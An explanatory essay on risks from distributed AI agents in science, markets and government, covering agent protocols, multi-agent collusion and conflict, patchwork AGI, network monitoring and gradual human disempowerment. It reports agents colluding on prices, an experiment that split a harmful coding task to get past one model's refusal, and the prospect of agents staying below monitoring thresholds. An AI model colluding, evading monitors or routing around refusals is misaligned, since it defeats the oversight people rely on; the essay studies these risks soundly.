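# Risks of distributed AI systems influencing scientific research, economic coordination and public decision-making

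## Distributed AI systems and how they reach science, markets and government

A distributed AI system consists of many AI agents, or many copies of one AI model, whose combined behaviour produces an outcome that none of them produces alone. One company may own all of them, or thousands of people may own one each. Such systems now help researchers write papers, operate business software and advise more than a billion people, so they can affect scientific findings, markets and government decisions. Suppose a chatbot recommends fixed-rate mortgages slightly too often. One borrower who follows its advice loses a little money, but if ten million follow it, lenders change their prices and the housing market shifts. An inspector who read any single conversation would find nothing alarming.

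An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools and acting with limited supervision. For example, an agent can search for flights, compare them, fill in the booking form and pay, while a chatbot only answers questions about them. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate text. Other software passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser and returns the results to the model. The person or organisation an agent acts for is called its principal. The term comes from law and economics, where a broker's client, for instance, is the broker's principal.

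An agent population is the set of agents that share a market, platform, archive or other environment and affect one another there. Its members do not have to exchange messages. Two pricing programs that respond to each other's posted prices belong to the same population even if their owners do not know about each other.

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group of people, machines or both to solve problems that its members could not solve separately. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives two human precedents. A research institution can solve an interdisciplinary problem that no single polymath could, because it divides the work. A financial market has no one in charge, but its prices combine the actions of traders who each respond to their own information and incentives. AI agents could work together in either way. A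 group with high collective intelligence can also be very good at solving problems that nobody outside it wanted solved.

### Four arrangements

Distributed systems differ a good deal in who could notice a fault and fix it. Faults are easiest to handle in a team of agents with one owner. Tomašev and colleagues describe such a team producing a financial report. An orchestrating agent splits up the job. One agent searches for market news and company filings, another extracts revenue and net income from the filings, and a third runs code to find trends in the figures. The orchestrator then summarises the results. No member of the team could have produced the report alone. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, lists real examples of such teams, including Anthropic's deep research agent and the team that OpenAI used to help reach a gold-medal-level solution to an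 International Mathematical Olympiad problem. When such a team goes wrong, its owner can inspect the whole chain and switch it off.

Copies of one model that advise millions of people form a looser system. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. The copies exchange no messages, but they have the same training, so a tendency in the model appears in every conversation where it is relevant. This raises the problem of correlated errors, which are mistakes that several systems tend to make on the same cases. ChatGPT runs on several models, but they all come from one developer. OpenAI can improve or damage all the copies with a single update.

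Agents with different owners also interact directly. A well-documented early case is Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents. Agents post in topic forums, comment and vote, while people may only watch. The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program first released in November 2025, according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026). *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that each owner sets up an agent through a few text files, and that the model behind it may be Claude, GPT or Gemini. In principle, Moltbook's agents are therefore a varied population acting for many owners.

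In practice, the agents on Moltbook shared a strong common influence. *Form Without Function* (2026) traces how they reach the site. OpenClaw runs continuously on the owner's computer, and the owner installs a Moltbook add-on. Every 30 minutes, the agent then fetches a file of instructions from Moltbook's server and follows them, checking the feed and perhaps commenting or writing a post. The instructions include the line "be the friend who shows up". Some of what looked like spontaneous sociability therefore came from one text, and whoever controls that text can redirect many people's agents at once.

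Moltbook's size is also uncertain. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) recounts that Matt Schlicht launched the site on 28 January 2026 and that it claimed 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours. But registering took a single request to the server with no proof of identity, and a human owner verified the agent only afterwards. Riegler and Gautam's early risk assessment of the site analysed 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from those three days. Unless their collection missed most of the traffic, few of the registered agents posted or commented.

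People and agents also work in mixed groups. At its September 2026 developer event, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Space, a workspace that people share with always-on personal agents called "dots". The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), lists company versions of dots that fill particular jobs, such as accounting, marketing or legal work. In such groups it can be hard to tell who made a decision. Tomašev and colleagues consider a group in which the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work, and people supply only narrow expertise or physical labour. People would still be in the loop, since they would do part of the work, but they would have no say over its purpose.

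These arrangements overlap. A dot in a shared workspace is also one of many copies of an OpenAI model, and it may use software that another firm runs.

### Three routes of influence

The most familiar route is advice. A scientist asks which hypothesis to test first, a saver asks which pension to choose, or an official asks for a summary of 4,000 replies to a public consultation. In each case a person makes the decision in their own name, and there may be no record of the AI's part in it. Because people can ignore advice, this route is the easiest to resist for anyone with the time and knowledge to check what the AI says, though the official with 4,000 replies probably has neither.

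Agents can also take actions such as buying, filing and publishing. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* (2026), Rafael Granados describes how a model without tools suggests a list of steps that the user must carry out, such as opening the calendar, creating the ticket and sending the email. This is tedious, but it gives a person the chance to stop each step. When an agent can place the order or submit the form itself, that check disappears unless the owner deliberately adds one. Agents can also increase the number of submissions an institution receives. A campaigner who once had time to write one objection to a planning application in an afternoon can have an agent file fifty, and the planning office must deal with them whether or not anyone there uses AI.

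The slowest route is through shared material that everyone later relies on, such as the scientific literature, computer code, product reviews and standard contract terms. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports in *Data Insights* that 25% of mathematics preprints (papers posted online before journal review) acknowledged the use of AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. In biology, 17% of preprints acknowledged a large language model. These figures count only disclosed use, so actual use may well be higher, and part of the increase in mathematics may reflect new habits of disclosure.

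Standard contract terms could change in the same way. If purchasing agents handle most of an industry's supply contracts and keep settling on the same liability clause, that clause becomes standard without anyone having chosen it for the whole industry. A small firm that has never used an agent then finds it in the next contract it receives. Such changes are also harder to undo than a bad purchase. By the time someone finds an error in the scientific record, for example, later papers have cited it and developers may have trained new models on it.

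### The protocols that connect agents

AI agents need a way to reach tools and a way to find other agents, and two open standards provide these. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects AI applications to tools and data. A tool's maker writes a small program, called an MCP server, that lists what the tool can do and accepts requests in a standard form. Any AI application that supports the protocol can then use the tool. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) describes servers for music software, 3D modelling and industrial robots. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) explains that agents from different vendors find one another through Agent Cards, which are published descriptions of agents, and then delegate tasks and return results over HTTP, the protocol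 that carries web pages. Both standards now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, a vendor-neutral body under the Linux Foundation. MCP joined in December 2025, and *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026) announced A2A's move in August 2026.

A2A is the less mature of the two. Rijo counts only five users of it among 22 AI firms. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Rachel Neriya Schifter describes how Eon, a cloud data company, used it to link parts of an in-house assistant. Eon would choose A2A again, but Schifter reports that the protocol does not carry the identity of the person who asked the question, or enough provenance (a record of where information came from) for a second person to check the answer. This is an engineering nuisance inside one company, but across several companies it would mean that the agent at the end of a chain of delegated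 tasks could not tell from the protocol for whom it was acting.

### How much of this exists

No one has counted the world's working agents, and the available figures measure capacity or traffic. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore support roughly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines data on chip sales with an index of how well chips perform at inference, which means running a trained model rather than training it.

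Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many AI agents could run at once in the next couple of years, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent. They use projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits AI chip production, to calculate how many chips the industry could produce from 2025 through 2027, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises the result as 30 to 170 million simultaneous agents on frontier models, or almost 2 billion on cheaper ones. Running day and night, the frontier agents would work as many hours per week as about 140 to 720 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has around 100 million knowledge workers.

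That estimate is better read as a ceiling than as a forecast. It assumes that all the chips run agents without a break, and it compares hours worked without accounting for the quality of the work. Li and Bye leave open whether demand will keep up or a glut will follow. In another Epoch publication, *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) found that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. The cost of a fixed level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year, which also supports demand.

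Connections between agents and tools are multiplying quickly. Developers downloaded the MCP software kits more than 700 million times in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million in November 2025. Download counts overstate use because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. A better measure is tool calls, which count how often models use connected tools. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users had reached 98 times their January level by August, although this multiple may partly reflect a small starting number.

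Even so, far more people still use AI for advice than to carry out tasks, at least among OpenAI's customers. ChatGPT Work and Codex, the company's agents for office work and programming, had more than 35 million weekly users in September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 in *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That is about 3% of the 1.2 billion who used ChatGPT.

Chat assistants, coding agents, teams of agents with a single owner, and connections to tools are all in everyday use. Always-on personal agents are only just arriving. OpenAI made dots available on some of its paid plans at the end of September 2026. Open dealings between agents with different owners are mostly at an early stage. Moltbook, ClawdLab and Beach.Science are closer to public experiments than to markets. ClawdLab and Beach.Science are platforms on which agents are meant to carry out research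 together.

Agents that would stand in for citizens are further off still. CIP imagines each citizen having an agent that works out how a proposed climate law would affect their household finances and local air, and tells legislators on what conditions the citizen would accept it. So far, CIP has been testing whether a language model given a demographic profile can predict how people who fit that profile answer survey questions, comparing its predictions with real answers from thousands of people in 70 countries. A model could do well on this test and still misjudge any particular person.

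### Four views of the consequences

There are four main views about where distributed AI systems will lead. Some people think the danger comes from interactions between agents. At the extreme, this includes patchwork AGI, the hypothesis that human-level general ability will first appear in a network of narrower agents rather than in one model. Others expect that people will gradually cease to matter to institutions that once depended on their work and consent. A more hopeful group believes that well-designed societies of agents could make better decisions than people or single models do now. Others regard AI as a social technology, comparable to markets and bureaucracies, which societies have long had to learn to live with and govern. Much of the disagreement is about questions that researchers can test: whether large numbers of agents make independent judgements or repeat the same one, whether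 agents that are safe individually are also safe as a group, and what has already changed in laboratories, markets and public offices. The rest is about who should set the goals of these systems and which rules could keep the systems to those goals.

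## The view that danger arises from interaction between agents

Developers usually test AI models one at a time before release. Proponents of the interaction view argue that such tests miss a class of dangers, because a group of agents can do harm that none of its members would do alone. Hammond, Chan and colleagues make this case in the most detail in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They leave out any risk that could arise in much the same way from a single system.

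Hammond and colleagues argue that alignment, which means getting an AI system to act on its principal's values and preferences, is not enough to make a group of agents safe. If every fishing company in a region had an agent that served it perfectly, each agent would send out another boat whenever that was profitable, and together they would deplete the region's fish stocks. This would happen because the companies' interests conflict, not because any agent malfunctioned, and better-aligned agents would only pursue those interests more effectively.

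### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The report sorts failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal choose incompatible actions. To demonstrate this, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, under which drivers move right to make way for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Although each model was following a good rule, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenarios, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The experimenters built in the conflict, so the result does not show how often it would happen on real roads.

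In a conflict, the agents' goals partly differ, and they reach an outcome that could have been better for some without being worse for anyone, as with the fishing companies. GovSim, a set of simulations by Piatti and colleagues, put 15 language models in charge of shared fishing grounds, pastures and industrial pollution. The most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

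Agents collude when they cooperate in situations where people need them to compete. After German petrol stations began adopting price-setting algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in places with two competing stations. These algorithms were much simpler than today's agents.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. But conflict and collusion could get worse, because the agents' objectives go against what people want from the group, and more capable agents pursue their objectives more effectively.

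### What makes these failures more likely

Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors that can contribute to any of the three failures. One is network effects, which depend on how agents are connected. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and answered ten factual questions from the new text after each rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. An average loss of around 6% per rewrite would produce this drop, and an editor comparing one rewrite with the previous version might well accept a loss that small. Attacks can also spread through a network. Gu and colleagues found that a single doctored image could pass from agent to agent through a simulated network of up to a million agents. The number of steps grew with the logarithm of the network's size, so doubling the network added only a fixed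 number of steps.

Selection pressure arises when people keep the agents that do well and drop the rest. Vallinder and Hughes had populations of models play a repeated game in which cooperation benefits everyone but each player can gain by taking advantage of the others. Later generations inherited the successful strategies. Claude populations kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time, while Gemini populations were often below 60%. GPT-4 populations started at around 70% and declined, which a test of one generation would have missed.

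Feedback becomes destabilising when agents react to one another faster than people can step in. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while automated traders responded to each other's sales. Later studies concluded that the algorithms contributed to this "flash crash" but did not start it. In a harmless case a year later, two pricing programs on Amazon kept adjusting to each other until a biology textbook was listed for $24 million.

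Three of the other factors are familiar from human affairs. Agents can hold private information and bluff with it. They can make threats or promises that nobody can call off, as the Soviet Union did with a system designed to launch its nuclear missiles automatically if its leaders were incapacitated. They can also be hacked, or help others hack.

The last factor is emergent agency, in which a group of agents has goals or abilities that none of its members has. It is the most speculative of the seven. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case among agents built on language models, and it is the only factor for which they offer no case study. Evidence of more ordinary group failures has grown since then. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated 15 such failures, including price-fixing and conformity, and found that warning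 the agents to behave fairly often did not prevent them.

### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means one system that can do any task people routinely do. Tomašev and colleagues think this level of ability may appear first in a network of agents that each fall short of it. They credit Eric Drexler's 2019 Comprehensive AI Services model as a precursor. Drexler argued that superintelligent capabilities were more likely to come from many coordinated services, each limited to its own task, than from a single all-purpose agent. The newer paper adds an account of what could go wrong in such a network and how to make it safer.

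The argument starts from AI models' uneven skills. A model may reason at PhD level about a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Tomašev and colleagues also note that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. This point is out of date, since by late 2026 models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

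Cost is a more important reason why AI systems specialize. A frontier model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy a cheaper one that is good enough. Developers also build software around a model to suit it to one field, which can make it worse at others. The result is a large supply of specialized systems. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) offers some support, finding that a team of models with 8 billion parameters matched a single 32-billion-parameter model with the same kinds of tools on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and having more of them makes it costlier to run.) Results were mixed when the team's coordinator didn't reason before assigning work.

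Once specialist agents exist, other agents gain by delegating to them. An agent can pass each part of a job to an agent with the right skill or tool, and split up any part that no single agent can do. Agents have some advantages over a human firm here, because they exchange information very quickly and one coordinator can in principle deal with every worker directly, without layers of managers.

Agents that have not worked together also need a common way to find and instruct one another before they can delegate tasks, which is why Tomašev and colleagues emphasize protocols such as MCP and A2A. If agents remain hard to connect, the network stays sparse and general ability comes later or not at all. Adoption could happen faster than safeguards can be built if connecting agents becomes almost effortless.

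Finally, the network can do things that no member can do alone. The paper's example is a team that writes a financial report even though none of its members could analyse a company's finances alone. If this happened in enough fields, the network would meet the definition of AGI. This might happen gradually, or suddenly if someone introduces a much better program for distributing tasks.

The example is weaker than it looks because its agents differ mainly in their tools, and a single agent with a search engine, a document reader and a code interpreter could write the same report. Showing that a network can do what no single agent can would require agents that differ in something a developer cannot simply add to one of them.

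### How anyone would notice

A developer can test a single model before deciding whether to release it, but a patchwork of agents has no release date and perhaps no one who could make that decision. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose watching the network for several signs. One is that groups of agents routinely solve problems in many fields that no member can solve alone. Another is that new combinations of agents produce new abilities at an increasing rate. A third is that some agents form stable clusters that exchange a great deal of information, which the paper calls "intelligence cores".

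Tests of single models would miss dangers that arise from interaction, because they measure what each agent can do alone. In a small example described by Hammond and colleagues, Jones and colleagues tried to get AI models to write code with security holes. Two models each succeeded less than 3% of the time on their own, because the more capable one refused and the weaker one, whose safeguards had been removed, lacked the skill. When the researchers split the task, sending the difficult but innocent-looking parts to the capable model and the rest to the weak one, 43% of attempts succeeded. People split the task in this experiment, but under the patchwork hypothesis, agents could do so themselves.

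Monitoring a network is harder than testing a model. Agents disappear, reappear and copy themselves, so it is hard to tell which ones belong to a cluster. Capable agents could learn the alarm thresholds and stay just below them, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest keeping some measurements secret. When agents have many owners, perhaps no one can see the whole network.

*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) presents a mathematical theory of when a division of labour will appear. Pairs of simulated agents repeatedly choose whether to go or defer. If both go, each loses 1 point. If both defer, each gets 3. If only one goes, it gets 6 and the other gets 2, an average of 4. Agents that choose independently, each using the best strategy available in that case, average only 2.5, so the group benefits if its members can tell who should take which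 role. They try to work this out from one another's track records.

Stable roles appear among agents when the "social loop gain" exceeds one. This gain is the product of four factors: how long agents' identities persist, how well they process what they observe, how accurately they can read one another's records, and how strong the shared rules about roles are. Above that threshold, roles may appear one after another, slowly enough for an overseer to follow, or in an avalanche without warning. Puelma Touzel shows that statistics gathered before the threshold can indicate which of the two will happen. A platform's owner could also keep the gain low, for instance by making agents' records harder to read.

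Puelma Touzel's model covers a simple game, and a division of labour is far from general intelligence. But the model points to a trade-off in making agents traceable. Tomašev and colleagues' four-layer defence would give every agent a permanent identity and a reputation, so that overseers can trace harm to an owner. In Puelma Touzel's model, lasting identities that others can read push a population over the threshold.

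### The sandbox economy

Patchwork AGI would need somewhere for agents to find and pay one another. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, calls this a sandbox economy, a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with each other. In one of the paper's examples, two people's assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. The assistant whose owner cares less gives way, and the other pays it in a special agent currency, which the first assistant can then spend on something its owner wants more.

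Agent economies differ in origin and permeability. People may design one intentionally, or it may emerge because many people happen to deploy agents. Permeability is how much events in the agent economy affect the human economy, and vice versa.

| | Permeable | Largely sealed |
|---|---|---|
| **Emergent** | Agents simply take part in the existing economy | A separate economy forms because people and agents find it hard to trade with each other |
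| **Intentional** | Designers build agent markets with controlled links to the human economy | Designers build a closed market for safe experiments |

The paper predicts an unplanned, permeable agent economy unless someone acts to prevent it. A completely sealed market would be useless, since agents create value by affecting the real world. If one company seals off its agents while its rivals connect theirs to real customers, it loses business and the economy stays as permeable as before. Companies or governments would therefore have to act together, which is hard to arrange. Developments since the paper appeared mostly fit this prediction. People connect their agents to business software, and OpenAI's dots do accounting and marketing work inside ordinary companies. But the large-scale trade between agents that the paper predicts has not yet arrived, so there is still time to design its markets.

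When AI agents' markets are closely connected to the human economy, a crash among the agents can spread to everyone. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a column, describes a fictional example set in July 2028. A bug at an internet company prompts thousands of agents to rent servers from other firms, whose agents mistake the rush for a cyberattack and lock out new customers. Companies switch to their own machines, power use jumps, and the electricity utilities' agents impose blackouts. This happens even though every agent does its job. Giving agents a separate currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, could limit how far such a crash spreads.

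Tomašev and colleagues expect the worst arrangement by default, but they are fairly hopeful about networks as such. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, they suggest that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can inspect and slow down transactions between agents, whereas the reasoning inside one large model is opaque.

### Whether better single models make networks unnecessary

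Perhaps these dangers will matter little, because one capable model will do the work of the whole network. Several comparisons from 2026 point that way. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies of agent teams and found that many of the reported gains arose because a team of five agents called the model many times, while the single model it was compared with often got one attempt. When the single model could answer several times and take the most common answer, 53 of 123 apparent team wins disappeared. In data from Choi and colleagues, one attempt was right 67.0% of the time on average. Taking the most common of five independent answers raised this to 74.7%, but having the five agents debate reduced it to 71.5%.

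Information theory gives a reason to expect little from such teams. Let *Y* be the right answer, *S* the information that every agent has, *X* the agents' private information and *H* the record of their discussion. If the private information adds nothing about the answer beyond what the agents share, so that *I*(*Y*; *X* | *S*) = 0, then the discussion adds nothing either, and *I*(*Y*; *H* | *S*) = 0. Agents that have all read the same prompt therefore cannot create evidence by discussing it. Discussion might still help them use the evidence better, but so might letting one agent reason for longer.

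Stronger models also do not seem to benefit more from working in teams. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared a single agent with a team, using several versions of Gemini, on questions that require linking several facts. Both improved with the model, but the single agent matched or slightly outperformed the team. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single agent with a planner-and-worker pair on business software. The pair helped on some difficult tasks, but its advantage shrank as the underlying model improved.

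Very long jobs are the main exception. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) explain this as a trade-off. An agent working alone makes more mistakes as it accumulates material. Passing the job to a fresh agent avoids this but loses some information in the handover note. Splitting the job helps once the harm from accumulated material exceeds the harm from lost information. From measurements on a bookkeeping task, Anchan and Sen predicted that a team would outperform a single agent on jobs longer than about 10 steps, and it did at 20, 50 and 100 steps. They also cite a team that completed a million-step puzzle without an error. But the advantage depends on single agents getting worse as material accumulates. If future models stop doing so, teams will have no advantage at any length, according to the formula.

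These results seriously weaken the idea that general ability will come from pooling skills, at least within one company's team. They apply much less to agents with different owners, because those agents have different information. Suppose three agents each know the result of one coin toss, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Any one or two of them can do no better than guessing, but all three together can answer with certainty. A more capable model wouldn't help without the missing toss. Similarly, improving a bank's model doesn't give it access to a supplier's private accounts. The financial-report example lacks this difference in information.

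Agents still have to pool what they know, and they can be bad at it. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence among debating agents, they did worse than random guessing among the four possible answers. The test used one openly available model, and other models may do better.

If single models win all of these contests, that would weaken only the patchwork hypothesis within the interaction view. Hammond and colleagues' argument does not require a group of agents to be more capable than its members. Rival companies will still compete, and their agents will meet in the same markets, even if every agent works flawlessly.

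## The view that people gradually lose influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if agents' markets never crash and every agent does what its owner asks. In the paper's account, economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people. Companies needed workers and customers, governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people believed them and passed them on. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to give people what they want.

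People also influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Kulveit and colleagues think that these actions depend on the need for people more than we notice, because nobody has seen a society without that need. A strike, for example, works only if the employer can't replace the strikers.

The paper describes two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, land or energy. Handing a task to an AI is neither of these. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of influence as permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost any realistic way to get it back.

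### The economy

Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US economy, and about 60% of the country's output has gone to pay for labour. A café can sell coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have it because an employer needs their work. If AI does that work, the wages stop, and companies earn more by serving whoever still has money to spend. In the extreme case, most economic activity would consist of AI operations supplying one another.

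Companies would have strong reasons to hand work and decisions over to AI. They can copy a trained model in minutes, while a human expert takes years to train, and minimum wages and social security contributions don't apply to software. A company that insisted on human oversight of every decision would lose business to faster rivals. The expectation of automation can also increase reliance on AI. If students think AI will soon do structural engineering, fewer of them will study it, and companies will then need AI to do the work because human engineers are scarce.

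Wages might give no early warning that people are losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise while people do the remaining tasks, then collapse shortly before AI takes over the last of them. Rising wages are therefore compatible with the theory, which makes it harder to test.

### The state

Governments have needed an educated workforce to tax and a willing population to staff their armies and offices. The paper credits this need with much of the spread of public education and political rights, including democratization in South Korea and Taiwan. Human staff also limit what a government can do, because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd and officials can apply a harsh rule leniently. AI systems that did these jobs would remove that limit, and taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages.

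The nearest existing case is the rentier state, which is funded largely by oil or other resource income. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses this comparison to argue that governments should tax AI use now, before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. Its claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is overstated. Saudi Arabia and Oman are better examples of relative disempowerment, since their governments provide generous services but allow citizens little political say. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, which suggests that institutions can survive resource wealth if they exist before it arrives.

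### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as competing to spread. Until now they could spread only through people, which limited the harm they could do, because a belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear with their community. If AI systems write, recommend and read much of the world's content, a harmful idea could persist without human believers.

A small example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies could adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. It did little damage. It spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

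*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and argues that disempowerment begins in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It cites the effects of social media algorithms on elections and political extremism as evidence, though researchers still dispute how large those effects are.

### How one loss leads to another

Governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments, so a healthy institution may be able to correct a failing one. The same connections can also spread the failure, as when tobacco companies used their profits for decades to influence both policy and public attitudes. AI companies have a similar interest in weak regulation.

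Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. This solves the economic problem, but citizens now depend on the government for their living while the government no longer depends on their taxes. A government that regulates AI-generated media to protect culture gains power over what people read. Giving voters more power leaves the state more exposed to whatever shapes voters' opinions.

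### A hypothetical flood defence

In this invented example, a river city can afford one flood wall. The wall could protect the north bank, which has a port and a data centre, or the south bank, where 3,000 people live. Ines lives on a south-bank street that flooded years ago because a drain was blocked. The drain is missing from the city's records. The city, the contractors and the residents all use AI agents, and every agent does its job properly.

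| Step | What Ines could once do | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** (state) | Show the drain to the engineer surveying her street | An agent writes the flood report from sensors and city records, and nobody visits |
| **Choice of bank** (economy) | Count as a worker and taxpayer the city could not afford to lose | The data centre pays most of the city's taxes, and few south-bank residents have jobs |
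| **Contract** (economy) | Raise the problem with a neighbour working for one of the bidders | Agents write the bids, compare them and check the winning design |
| **Public comments** (state) | Collect 40 letters that a planning officer would read | Agents file thousands of comments, and another agent summarises them for the council |
| **Public opinion** (culture) | Get a local reporter to print her photographs of the flood | Most people hear about the plan from assistants that summarise the city's report |
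| **Election** (state) | Vote for a candidate with a different plan | She still can, but every candidate relies on the same report and the same tax revenue |

The council builds the northern wall, and Ines's street floods again. The engineer might have ignored her in the past too, so she has lost a series of chances to be heard. Some would be easy to restore. For instance, the city could require a site visit, which might be enough to find the drain. The choice of riverbank is harder to fix, because the council has a financial reason to favour the data centre even when it knows about the drain.

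Whether this is disempowerment or ordinary delegation depends on what the council can still do. If it can hire engineers to redo the survey and can risk annoying the data centre's owner, it has only delegated. If nobody has trained as a flood engineer for 20 years, taking the decision back would be much harder.

### Would ownership, votes and law be enough?

Tom Davidson objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people don't need to work to own things. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If *l* is labour's share of income and *k* is the fraction of capital that people own, people receive *l* + *k*(1 − *l*) of the total. When *k* is 1, they receive everything, even if wages fall to zero. If AIs did earn wages, governments could tax them. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* added that companies already serve shareholders who have no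 part in running them.

This is a good answer to the claim that humanity as a whole would become poor, but Ines could still become poor if she owns no shares. Davidson accepts that power would become very concentrated. One remedy he suggests is for the state to give everyone capital, paid for by taxes on AI, and let them spend only the returns. They would then have an income that didn't depend on the state's annual budget.

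David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, replied to the ownership argument in an interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, published in January 2026. He said that England's aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth, and that its kings lost their power while keeping their title. In the discussion under Davidson's post, Kulveit cited Britain's tax office, which still collects revenue in the king's name although the king has almost no say over it.

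The royal example is weaker than it looks. As another commenter pointed out, Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and later drove out James II, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss of influence. Duvenaud concedes that people might go on collecting a small share of a huge AI economy forever, which could make everyone rich. Ownership therefore seems more likely to protect people's living standards than their control over the economy.

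Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. This is evidence that formal rights can outlast economic usefulness, although pensioners also have allies among workers who expect to retire one day. Duvenaud worries that unemployed citizens would have time to protest constantly, and that governments which no longer needed their work would restrict their freedom. Wiblin noticed a tension in this argument, which implies that people would lose their political rights because they had become effective campaigners.

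Davidson also asks why the few people who run the leading governments and AI companies would let themselves lose power, when truthful AI advisers could warn them. Kulveit answers that this depends on whom a government's AI serves. If it serves the institution, elected leaders may end up approving whatever it recommends. If it serves the president personally, the country is moving towards dictatorship. Ordinary citizens lose influence in both cases, so this answer gives more support to the claim that most people would be disempowered than to the claim that everyone would be.

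Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the main thing missing from the scenario is resistance. He says it contains only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas a society sliding towards disaster would produce protest movements and political conflict. This is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss attempts to resist and explain how these could backfire. They expect those who resist to lose out to those who don't. They also think limits on AI would mostly be stopgaps, because costly limits tempt companies to evade them and work poorly unless many countries adopt them. But they don't treat the loss of influence as inevitable, because they believe people can still intervene.

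### Could everyone's own agent protect them?

If Ines had a loyal agent, it could read the flood report, notice the missing drain and lodge an objection. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing such representatives. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025) explains why they would help only a little. Companies and governments would have agents too, and could afford better ones. Today humans do a company's thinking, so a clever individual can sometimes outwit it. A resident's cheap agent might have no such chance against a company's expensive one. A company can also design its agents to work together, while thousands of residents' agents would each pursue slightly different goals.

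How much an agent's ability matters probably depends on the dispute. A cheap agent can point out a missing drain as well as an expensive one, but it may do badly in a long negotiation over compensation. Kulveit admits that there is no good theory of how AIs of unequal ability bargain with each other.

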